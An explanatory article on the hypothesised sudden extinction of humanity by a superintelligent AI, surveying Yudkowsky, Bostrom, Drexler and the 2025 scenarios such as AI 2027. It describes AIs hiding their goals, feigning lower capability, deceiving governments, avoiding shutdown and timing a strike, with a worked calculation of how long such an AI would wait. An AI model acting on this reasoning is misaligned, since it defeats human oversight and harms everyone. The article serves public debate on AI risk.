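# Sudden simultaneous human extinction by AI: how the scenario is imagined and why its mechanics are disputed

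## What is the scenario?

Sudden simultaneous human extinction by AI is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence far more capable than people kills every human being within seconds or hours, before anyone knows that an attack is under way. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. In June 2022 he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", an essay explaining why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) to kill everyone. In a few lines near the top of the list, an AI gets microscopic machines made that copy themselves, spread across the world unnoticed, and then all act together. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with such a mind looks at least as deadly as a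 world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Critics were quoting the passage within a week. Similar stories go back to the 1980s, and others have followed.

Yudkowsky calls it a "lower-bound model", meaning that an AI smarter than humans could do at least this well. He argues that a human has already thought of one plan that would work, so such an AI could use that plan and would probably find a better one. He does not predict that it would choose these particular machines. He bases the plan on earlier engineering studies of molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of complex objects by machines that place molecules one by one), which he takes to show the least that such machines could do. An early reply, *Contra EY* (2022), points out that he only implies a rapid timeline, without stating one, and that he takes little interest in the exact method.

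In *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander defends this lack of interest in the exact method by imagining a sceptic who demands to know how the CIA could possibly kill him. When the man hears about guns, he decides to wear a bulletproof vest and declares himself invincible. The comparison is fair up to a point, but guns are known to work, whereas nobody has built the machines in Yudkowsky's plan. If that plan turns out not to work, it doesn't establish a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. His defenders would then need a different plan, or would have to trust that a superintelligence could find one.

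### What has to be true

For the scenario to happen as Yudkowsky tells it, seven conditions have to hold.

1. The AI has a motive to strike at once. It must gain more from killing everybody than from hiding, bargaining or outcompeting people, and more from a single blow than from a slow campaign. The usual reason for the single blow is that people with any warning could fight back.
2. A suitable device is physically possible. Yudkowsky's choice is a replicator, a machine that makes copies of itself from materials around it, so that a tiny first batch could become enough for a planet.
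3. The AI has a fast and secret route to building the device. Software has no hands. The design must pass into matter through somebody's equipment, and it must work before anyone notices and intervenes.
4. The device reaches every person, wherever people live and however they shelter.
5. Everyone dies at a common moment. Otherwise the first deaths warn the rest.
6. No group able to rebuild the population survives.
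7. The AI keeps running. Power stations, chip factories and repair crews depend on human labour today, and an AI that kills the people who maintain it needs a replacement ready.

The choice of device is closely tied to the AI's own survival. Alexander's main doubt about a plan that only kills people is that the power plants would stop, the data centres would lose power and the AI would "die" too. He thinks such a plan would suit only an AI with very strange goals. Self-copying machines appeal to writers partly because they could also form an industrial base and keep the electricity on. But then one technology would have to serve as both the weapon and the workforce. Alexander compares that to the technology of the year 10,000 rather than the year 2500. He grants that it may be physically impossible, though he sees the existence of living things as a strong hint that it can be done.

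In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a looser chain that covers many kinds of AI catastrophe: a hazardous process begins, it spreads, human intervention fails, and recovery fails. They insist that each link needs its own argument and that evidence for one does not carry over to the others. A sudden strike is supposed to leave no time to intervene and no survivors to recover. This makes the scenario simple to describe, but it depends heavily on those two demanding conditions.

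If each of the seven conditions had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 48 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it would have a chance of about 8 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate a probability of extinction. A believer can reasonably argue that the figures are high because the conditions share a cause. An AI clever enough to invent the device in secret is probably also good at getting it everywhere.

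The product is also only the probability of this particular scenario. An AI that killed everyone over ten years would fail the fifth condition but still cause human extinction. Ruling out the replicator doesn't rule out extinction either, since the AI might use some other device. But any substitute would have to reach and kill everyone, and the AI would have to keep running afterwards, so the lower-bound argument leaves its defenders with more to prove than it first seems to.

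### The AI and its motive

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and strategy, but the threshold is vague. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he doesn't think there is one standard definition. He defined it as an AI that is better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. The difference between surpassing any one human and surpassing all of them combined matters for a sudden strike. An AI that outdoes the best living chemist is still far from outdoing all chemists together, and in the scenario it must invent, alone and unobserved, something that whole professions have not.

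A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. MIRI thinks a superintelligence is very likely to be misaligned. The standard argument that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily correct its goals is the orthogonality thesis, which Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, summarises as the view that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, good or bad.

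The usual reason for expecting such an AI to harm people is a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An AI could therefore have reason to harm people without hating them. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill humans to keep them from switching it off, or to make paperclips from their bodies. People could also obstruct an AI by building another superintelligence with different goals, which would be a much more serious opponent than they are.

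The argument is still conditional. Sienicki and Sienicki note that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Even an AI with a reason to stop people from interfering has only a reason to disarm them. The argument needs further premises, about what would be easiest and safest for the AI, to conclude that it would kill people, and more still to conclude that it would kill everyone in the same second.

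### Growth, takeover, collapse, extinction

Arguments about AI doom often mix up four different events. The first is fast growth in AI ability. The second is takeover, in which an AI gains lasting control over humanity, whether or not it kills anyone. The third is collapse, which here means that civilisation permanently loses the ability to recover, though people may still be alive. The fourth is extinction, in which no people are left.

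An AI's abilities can grow quickly without the AI taking over. MIRI's favourite illustration of speed is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and within three days played it better than any human. The same is true of the field more broadly. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the news site Axios that models are developing faster than humans can anticipate. Yet Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) relates that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. That judgement covers only current systems, and the same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously and on their own.

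Researchers have long disagreed about how fast the growth will be. MIRI expects a feedback loop in which each improvement to an AI makes it better at improving itself. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), expects a smoother climb, in which the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Still, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden leap in ability. He nonetheless thinks the sudden strike is very unlikely.

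A takeover could leave civilisation intact. People might hand over the running of companies, ministries and armies to AI systems, live comfortably for a generation, and then discover that they cannot take any of it back. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment and count it as an existential catastrophe even if everyone is healthy and prosperous. Some people who do not expect extinction also fear this outcome. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who thinks a good future with AI is possible, wrote in a 2026 post that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

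Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. Kasirzadeh describes a path with no single attack, on which many smaller AI-driven harms weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation cannot recover. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to life after the collapse. Anyone who claims that collapse would cause extinction therefore has to explain how these survivors would die.

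The four events also aren't stages that have to happen in order. An AI that killed everyone and then lost its electricity would have caused extinction without gaining lasting control, and the collapse Kasirzadeh describes could happen without an AI in charge.

### Who believes it

Yudkowsky remains the scenario's chief proponent, along with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They are more confident about extinction than about its timing. MIRI holds that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the two call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but deny that the title expresses complete certainty. They say there that the AI would most likely consume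 the Earth for resources and wipe people out in the process. That could take anywhere from an afternoon to many years, so a reader could accept their account and still doubt that everyone would die at the same moment.

Christiano is the clearest example of someone who rejects the sudden-strike scenario but still fears AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in answer to "AGI Ruin", he says that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this may well look like an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance. But he thinks it very unlikely that a single failure would bring rapid doom through an AI that easily builds nanotechnology. He argues that by the time any AI could do that, earlier systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research,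 so the nanotechnology would arrive in a world very different from today's. His objection is to the order of events, so it would hold even if such nanotechnology were physically possible.

Holden Karnofsky raises a similar worry in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, where he argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. By defeat he means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and two of those three outcomes leave survivors. Alexander keeps the exotic technology open as a possibility, but he gives more room to a path on which the AI waits, behaves well, and lets people automate the economy and the armed forces. After that it can kill everyone however it likes, without needing exotic technology.

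Others reject both the strike and the wider fear of AI doom. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, told Axios readers that any estimate of AI doom is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. The economist Noah Smith puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, a figure given in the list of debates in Shapira's *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. The Hinternet's essay *Consciousness Still Matters* objects on philosophical grounds that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case makes sense only if machines come to have real wants, and that the two men dismiss this question. Sienicki and Sienicki argue instead that what a system does depends on its abilities, its permissions and the safeguards around it, whether or not it is conscious. Their argument seems better for the narrow purpose of predicting a strike, since a system that reliably selects effective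 plans would be dangerous with or without an inner life, but it doesn't show that such a system would select a sudden strike.

A Lawfare review of the 2025 book calls its central thesis unproven but does not reject it. The review leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

People's "p(doom)" figures, their personal probabilities of an AI catastrophe, are little help in sorting out who believes what. Axios's list includes 99.99 per cent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is reporting a gut feeling. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies at once, and Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction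 by "doom" while others include collapse or the loss of control.

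## How have writers told it since the 1980s?

The earliest version of the story has no hostile AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced molecular nanotechnology to a wide readership. He expected it to bring cures and cheap abundance, but he also wrote a chapter on its dangers, and readers mostly remembered one of them, a replicator that gets loose.

### Runaway machines

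Drexler imagined a replicator that takes a thousand seconds, about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself, with every copy doing the same. He calculated that after ten hours and 36 doublings there would be more than 68 billion of them. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw materials, though Drexler knew they would run out long before that. He worried that a mistake too small to see could become a planetary problem before anyone had organised a response. He described tough artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete natural ones, blow about like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the "grey goo" problem.

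Grey goo could end in extinction, but it otherwise has little in common with a sudden strike. The machines have no motive and do not prepare in secret, and people near the leak would die well before people on the other side of the world. Drexler also warned that states could turn replicators and AI systems into weapons, but the accident became the better-known scenario.

### What Yudkowsky forecast in 1999

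Yudkowsky at first feared Drexler's nanotechnology and saw AI as the way to avert the danger. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He proposed building a self-improving AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set a target date of 2010, and preferably 2005, because he thought 2010 was the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly.

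Another of Yudkowsky's early essays also gives the year 2010, and at least one reviewer has misreported it. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book for the Guardian in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The phrase is Yudkowsky's, but he was estimating when molecular nanotechnology would arrive, as the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) correctly reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*.

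*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 essay by Ben Garfinkel, quotes a long passage in which Yudkowsky discussed how fast engineers were learning to work at smaller scales. He recalled a graph on which they reached the atomic scale around 2035, gave Drexler's estimate as 2013, and added: "My own guess would be no later than 2010." Separately, he wrote that deliberate misuse of the technology was virtually certain, and that civilisation would end up either creating superintelligence or wiping itself out, possibly after several rounds of war and recovery. His best guess was that this would be settled soon, but he gave no year for human extinction.

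The two quotations differ, probably because they come from different versions of the essay. Both give 2010 as the date for the machines, but titotal's quotation puts Drexler's estimate, as of 1995, at 2015. That fits a forecast of "remarkable results around 2015" that Elon University records Drexler making in 1993.

Still, the reviewer's mistake is easy to make. Garfinkel himself lists the passage under the heading of predicting near-term extinction, and Yudkowsky did expect trouble soon after the technology arrived. In January 1999 he told a mailing list, in the thread *Re: Major Technologies*, that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive and that somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo. That August, in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he expected nearly everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first working machine, "if the planet is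 still around". He was wrong that the technology would arrive by 2010, and because it never arrived, his view that disaster would probably follow soon after remains untested.

Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier. Garfinkel thinks the old forecast is still evidence that Yudkowsky holds dramatic views with too much confidence, but admits he chose his examples to make that case.

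### From accident to ambush

Grey goo reached a much wider public through "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in the magazine Wired by Bill Joy, who had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who told him that technology would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He thought a laboratory accident could release grey goo, but he worried at least as much that individuals might soon be able to cause destruction that had once required a state.

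Two years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom ranked accidental grey goo only sixth among the ways humanity might meet a sudden end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war, and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

Grey goo's main weakness is that, however fast the machines copy themselves, a swarm that starts in one place has to cross the planet, and people can see it coming. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, an essay from the mid-2000s, Kurzweil described a two-phase attack that might get round this. The machines first spend several weeks spreading through the world's living matter, using about one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. Then they all start multiplying where they are. Growing a thousand trillionfold takes only about 50 doublings, which Kurzweil put at about 90 minutes.

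That figure assumes a doubling every 108 seconds. With Drexler's illustrative doubling time of a thousand seconds, the second phase would last about 14 hours. Either way, most of the time needed falls in the hidden phase, when nobody is dying. Later writers kept this idea. Kurzweil's attackers were not AIs, though, and he was arguing that people should build defences in advance, a kind of immune system against hostile machines.

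### AI enters the story

By 2008 Yudkowsky had come to see AI, rather than nanotechnology, as the danger. "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in a volume on global catastrophes, describes an AI that thinks much faster than people but has no way to act on the physical world. To gain one, it uses proteins ordered from commercial laboratories to make its first molecular machines. Yudkowsky imagined the whole process taking about a week.

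In the chapter, people die because the AI rearranges all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, including the matter they are made of, and not because it ambushes them. Yudkowsky stressed the AI's speed, writing that by the time a person has finished thinking "I should do something" the contest is over, but he did not claim that everyone would die at the same moment.

This AI did not need an economy behind it either. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson the same year, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture a small programming team in a basement. When pressed on how big a jump he expected, he suggested that world output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, once the AI had the right nanotechnology. If it took exactly a week, output would have to double about every two and a half hours. Garfinkel reports the exchange and thinks the arguments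 for such a leap are very weak.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described an AI that hides its real aims during a covert preparation phase, then enters an overt phase that may begin with a strike to eliminate humanity. To make the effect "sudden and uniform", he suggested, the AI could first let replicators spread around the world at concentrations too low to detect. At a set time, they would build weapons everywhere at once. This closely resembles Kurzweil's two phases, except that an AI chooses the moment. In Bostrom's alternative, the AI is so sure of winning that it doesn't bother to target people, who die within days or weeks as it covers the planet with power plants and computers.

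The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" came later, and titotal traces it to a Twitter post by Yudkowsky of 15 September 2021. Strictly, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but nanotechnology writers use the word for any very stiff, strongly bonded material. The "bacteria" are machines, and titotal suspects that Yudkowsky used the word "bacteria" as poetic licence, to make them feel more real. Drexler had already called his replicators "bacteria" in 1986.

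In the 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", the AI gets its first machines the same way as in the 2008 version. The machines live on sunlight and common elements in the air, travel on high-altitude winds, hide in people's bloodstreams and "strike on a timer". The timer and the hiding place inside each victim make it possible to imagine everyone dying in the same second. Critics later used the essay's phrase "diamondoid bacteria" to mock people who worry about AI.

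### Three stories from 2025

The versions so far are sketches, some of them only a few sentences long. In 2025 several writers tried to tell the whole story, with dates and characters, which gives readers specific claims to disagree with. One of them, the forecaster Eli Lifland, explained the appeal in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that plenty of people said there would be "some sort of AI takeover" but hardly anyone worked out what it would look like.

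Lifland published his own attempt in April 2025 with the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and two others. *The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the story as their "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. The story has two endings, and humanity goes extinct in the one where the leading American company decides not to slow down.

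In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, humanity loses control years before anyone dies. During 2028 a misaligned American AI persuades its government that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special zones where AI runs the factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to serve everyone. The agreement is really a bargain between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals.

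Consensus-1 then waits. Most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people live on a generous basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each quiet week. By early 2030 the robot economy has run out of room and starts building on land that people use. In mid-2030 the AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases, then triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, while robots scan the victims' brains and store the scans.

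This AI already controls industry, the armed forces and most governments, so it doesn't need surprise to win. It kills people because they are in the way. The infection is also not expected to reach everyone, which is why the story includes the drones.

*AI 2027* is the most detailed recent account of a near-simultaneous extinction. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that a biological attack was unlikely to wipe out humanity so cleanly. Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, largely conceded the point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. His gut feeling was that real events would be much messier, perhaps more like a war than a single decisive strike, and he said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim once governments trusted a deceptive superintelligence.

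*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is a much messier version. Clymer says the story is "not a prediction" and calls it his worst nightmare. Halfway through, he interrupts it to say that he is 22, hasn't studied biology seriously since high school, and is finding it hard to write the plans of something far cleverer than himself. He says his guesses are probably wildly off.

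Clymer's AI, U3, secretly takes over its own company's computers in March 2026. Rival AIs are growing stronger every day, so waiting for governments and companies to hand it power would be too risky. It develops biological weapons in secret laboratories whose staff think they are working on medicine. It also tricks the United States and China into a war, hoping they will use their nuclear weapons on each other, but they don't. The diseases appear about two weeks into the war, though the story's dates don't quite agree on the month.

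After that, people have plenty of warning. Hospitals report hundreds of cases on the first day and thousands on the next. The two countries make peace and governments order lockdowns. When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers vaccines to any state that surrenders. Russia accepts, and other powers fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and attack U3's hidden bases, many of which turn out to be decoys. By January 2027, about seven months after the first cases, 3 per cent of the world's population is alive, which would be about 250 million people. U3 could kill the survivors once robots have replaced its human workers, but it has kept "a grain of morality" and houses them under glass domes.

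The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* summarises the plot as Sable killing off humanity with an engineered disease, targeting AI researchers first. In the book, though, the disease leaves survivors who depend on Sable for treatment and on machines for labour. The last people die later, when a far more capable Sable turns the planet to its own uses.

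In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the two authors say that their story "isn't a prediction". They explain that each choice they made may look plausible, but a few such choices in a row make any particular path very unlikely. They believe the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it. The Publishers Weekly review of the book goes further than they do, describing them as certain that everyone will die if anyone develops superintelligence.

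### The versions compared

| Version | What kills people | What stays hidden | What starts the killing | First death to last | Survivors | The AI's industry beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Escaped replicators | Nothing | An accident | Days | None, unless people have prepared defences | No AI involved |
| *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, mid-2000s | Replicators | Several weeks of thin spread | A switch to rapid copying | About 90 minutes | None mentioned | No AI involved |
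| Yudkowsky, 2008 | An AI with nanotechnology | The AI's first machines | The AI puts all matter to its own use | Not stated | None | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Weapons built by replicators | The AI's aims and the replicators | A set time | Sudden, with no figure | None | Little or none |
| "AGI Ruin", 2022 | Machines in the bloodstream | The machines' spread | A timer | The same second | None | None beyond the machines |
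| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Engineered diseases, then drones | The AI's goals and the infection | A deliberate trigger | Hours for most people, longer for the rest | A few, whom drones then kill | A worldwide robot economy |
| Clymer, 2025 | Engineered diseases, after a war | The AI's control of computers, its laboratories and bases | Release of the diseases | 97 per cent dead in about seven months | 3 per cent, kept in domes | Small secret bases with human workers |
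| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, 2025 | An engineered disease, then the AI's use of the planet | The AI's aims and its part in the disease | Release of the disease | Two stages, far apart | None | Grows after the disease |

The clearest change is from accident to intent. In the 1980s the machines were dangerous because nobody was controlling them, whereas from 2008 on the danger comes from an AI that controls them and can choose when to act. Writers need that choice to make everyone die together, since nothing would delay an accident until the machines had spread everywhere. Drexler's warning about states shows that deliberate attacks were part of the discussion from the start, but at first the attackers were human.

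Writers have only partly moved from machines to biology. Nanotechnology still exists in *AI 2027*, but the AI kills people with something else. One likely reason for the shift is credibility, since everybody knows that diseases can spread around the world. In a 2023 comment on titotal's essay, Kokotajlo guessed at about a 50 per cent chance that superintelligences would produce some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent that it would be diamondoid.

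Replicators can also serve as the AI's workforce, but a disease can't, so the scenarios published in 2025 need another one. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have people build the robots first, in an economy that would double in size in about a year if it had to stand alone. That is extremely fast by human standards, but far slower than the doubling time of two and a half hours implied in the 2008 debate. Clymer gives his AI human recruits, and in the 2025 book the weakened survivors build up the industry that replaces them.

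This also changes what has to stay secret. Yudkowsky's machines must go completely unnoticed, whereas in *AI 2027* the robots and factories are in full view, and until the last few months the main secret is the AI's goals. That may be easier to believe, since people would have to misjudge an AI rather than overlook an invention. But the AI then spends years among people who could, at least at first, catch it lying, and only the final strike is sudden.

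None of the three 2025 stories has everyone dying in the same second. In the one that comes closest, the killing takes hours and is followed by a hunt for survivors. In Clymer's story, the AI never kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are the most confident of extinction, describe it happening in stages.

### Pathogens in human hands

The people who run AI companies now mostly talk about disease as well, but they imagine a human attacker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private says they worry most about a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The leaders picture a person or a state using an AI model to help create it. The reporters call this plausible but not likely. They don't say how many leaders they asked, but in June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Wang, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind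 and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, signed an open letter warning about biological weapons made with AI's help.

This resembles the 2025 stories in its silent spread and late discovery, but the AI in it needn't be misaligned or superintelligent. It could do exactly what its user asks, so giving it the right goals would be no protection if those goals included obeying the wrong person. It also needs no plan for surviving without people. So the remedies the reporters discuss are limits on what models will help with and better detection of outbreaks.

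The scale is different too. Axios cites a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar means of mass harm at 12 per cent by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, about one in every eight thousand people worldwide, or more than 100 billion dollars of damage.

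## Why would an AI kill everyone at once and without warning?

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence, unlike a person who releases a pathogen, would have a particular reason to want everyone to die at the same moment. He gave his reasoning in September 2021, nine months before "AGI Ruin", in an exchange of written comments with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk.

Tallinn had suggested that doom might come slowly. He wrote that an AI would try to make its victory as certain as possible, not as quick as possible. He also thought it might race to claim the far edge of the reachable universe first and deal with the solar system later. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would prioritize certainty, but argued in five steps that this would make doom come quickly.

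1. Humans could build a rival. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, with different goals. Yudkowsky called killing everyone the obvious way to prevent this, and probably the cheapest.
2. A visible attack invites responses that the AI cannot foresee. It can prepare for whatever it has read about or observed, but somebody might have a plan that has "not left any shadow on the Internet".
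3. Waiting in secret improves the odds. While people suspect nothing, the AI raises its chance of success from 90 per cent to 99 per cent and then to 99.9999 per cent.
4. Waiting also has a price. As the universe expands, distant galaxies slip out of reach for good, and an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible loses a little with every delay. It waits until a further delay would cost more than it gains.
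5. It then acts everywhere together, so that nobody has time to react to anybody else's death.

In this scenario, people would notice nothing until everyone died within about three seconds. Yudkowsky imagined that humanity would already have been doomed for perhaps a week without knowing it.

Tallinn replied that he had somehow overlooked the possibility that humans could still be a threat, and that he saw no obvious flaws in the scenario. He wondered whether people could use that threat to influence the AI. Yudkowsky doubted it, arguing that a superintelligence would see through a bluff and could prepare a first strike in secret, and that people could not check that it would keep a promise once they could no longer threaten it.

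Yudkowsky assumed an AI with "nearly sure capabilities like nanotech" and asked how it would use them. If he is right, the five steps explain why an AI with such technology would strike suddenly, but they give no reason to think the technology is possible.

### How long would it wait?

An example with invented numbers shows how steps 3 and 4 work together, though Yudkowsky gave no formula. In this example, an AI that struck today would have a 10 per cent chance of losing. Each week of secret preparation would divide that chance by ten, but the delay would also lose the AI about 4 parts in a trillion of everything it values.

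The first week of waiting cuts the AI's chance of losing from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI loses almost nothing by the delay. Each later week helps less. The eleventh cuts the chance from 10 in a trillion to 1 in a trillion, a gain of 9 parts in a trillion against a loss of 4 from the delay. A twelfth week would gain less than 1 part in a trillion and still lose 4, so the AI strikes after 11 weeks.

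Now suppose that there is a 0.1 per cent chance each week that somebody switches on a rival superintelligence, and that the first AI would then lose everything. Waiting a second week still makes sense, because it cuts the chance that its attack fails from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A third week would cut that chance by only 0.09 percentage points while adding a 0.1 per cent risk of a rival, so the AI strikes after two weeks. It accepts a risk of failure a billion times larger than the patient AI did.

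| Cost of one week's delay (invented) | Weeks it waits | Chance of losing when it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 parts in a trillion | 11 | 1 in a trillion |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 10 per cent |

So the AI's policy depends on what it risks by waiting. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if people were about to start up a competing superintelligence, that danger would far outweigh a few lost galaxies, and the AI would act sooner. Likewise, if there is a 0.1 per cent chance each week that somebody uncovers the plan and stops it, the AI should again wait only two weeks.

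The example also assumes that the AI must strike eventually, but an AI with modest goals might do better by trading with people indefinitely. And it assumes that preparation keeps lowering the AI's chance of losing. If human defences improved as fast as the AI did, that chance would stay at 10 per cent and the AI would gain nothing by waiting.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* for an AI that cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains why the AI's behavior would change at a threshold. While an agent is weak, it does best by trading with others and giving its operators no reason to shut it down. Once it can take what it wants and resist being shut down, it no longer needs to do either.

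Bostrom calls the strength an AI would wait for a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. His theory explains why an AI would attack without warning, but not why it would kill everyone at once. An AI with that advantage could turn on people without killing anyone, by locking them out of their own weapons and computers. Yudkowsky adds an account of how an AI would calculate when to stop waiting, and a reason for it to kill everyone at once.

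Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how strong everyone else is, so even a weapon that nobody else has may not be enough. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. One member of an online reading group suggested, in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its first atom bombs on Soviet cities. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

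In the same discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could give an AI project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

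One objection to step 3 is that waiting helps an AI only if it gains on everyone else in the meantime, and everyone else may have AI systems too. Yudkowsky replies that the gain may be invisible. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to wait a year while pretending to be less intelligent than it is. Progress would look disappointing until the weapon appeared.

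He gave a second reply that same September, in a comment on one of Christiano's essays. He granted that before any AI can hide its actions completely, one will be able to hide 95 per cent of what they mean. But he argued that this earlier AI won't act, because it doesn't want people to catch it. Ability can therefore rise smoothly while visible attacks stay at zero and then arrive all at once. This seems right for an AI that judges its own limits well, but one that overestimates how well it can hide will try something and fail, and people will learn from the failure.

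### Surprise doesn't require synchrony

The move from step 2 to step 5 is weaker than it looks, because to achieve surprise the AI needs only to stop people who could respond effectively from finding out in time. These might include military commanders, the staff of AI companies and the people who run chip factories. The AI would not need to surprise a fisherman on a remote island, because he could not build a rival superintelligence. It could attack a few hundred thousand people first and the rest over the following months. In Yudkowsky and Soares's own 2025 story, Sable targets AI researchers first.

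Yudkowsky would answer that the AI can't be sure which people could stop it. The most dangerous response would be one it hasn't thought of, from someone it hasn't noticed, so the safest course is to kill everyone at once. If the machines in his scenario are already inside every human body, setting them all to act at the same second takes no extra effort.

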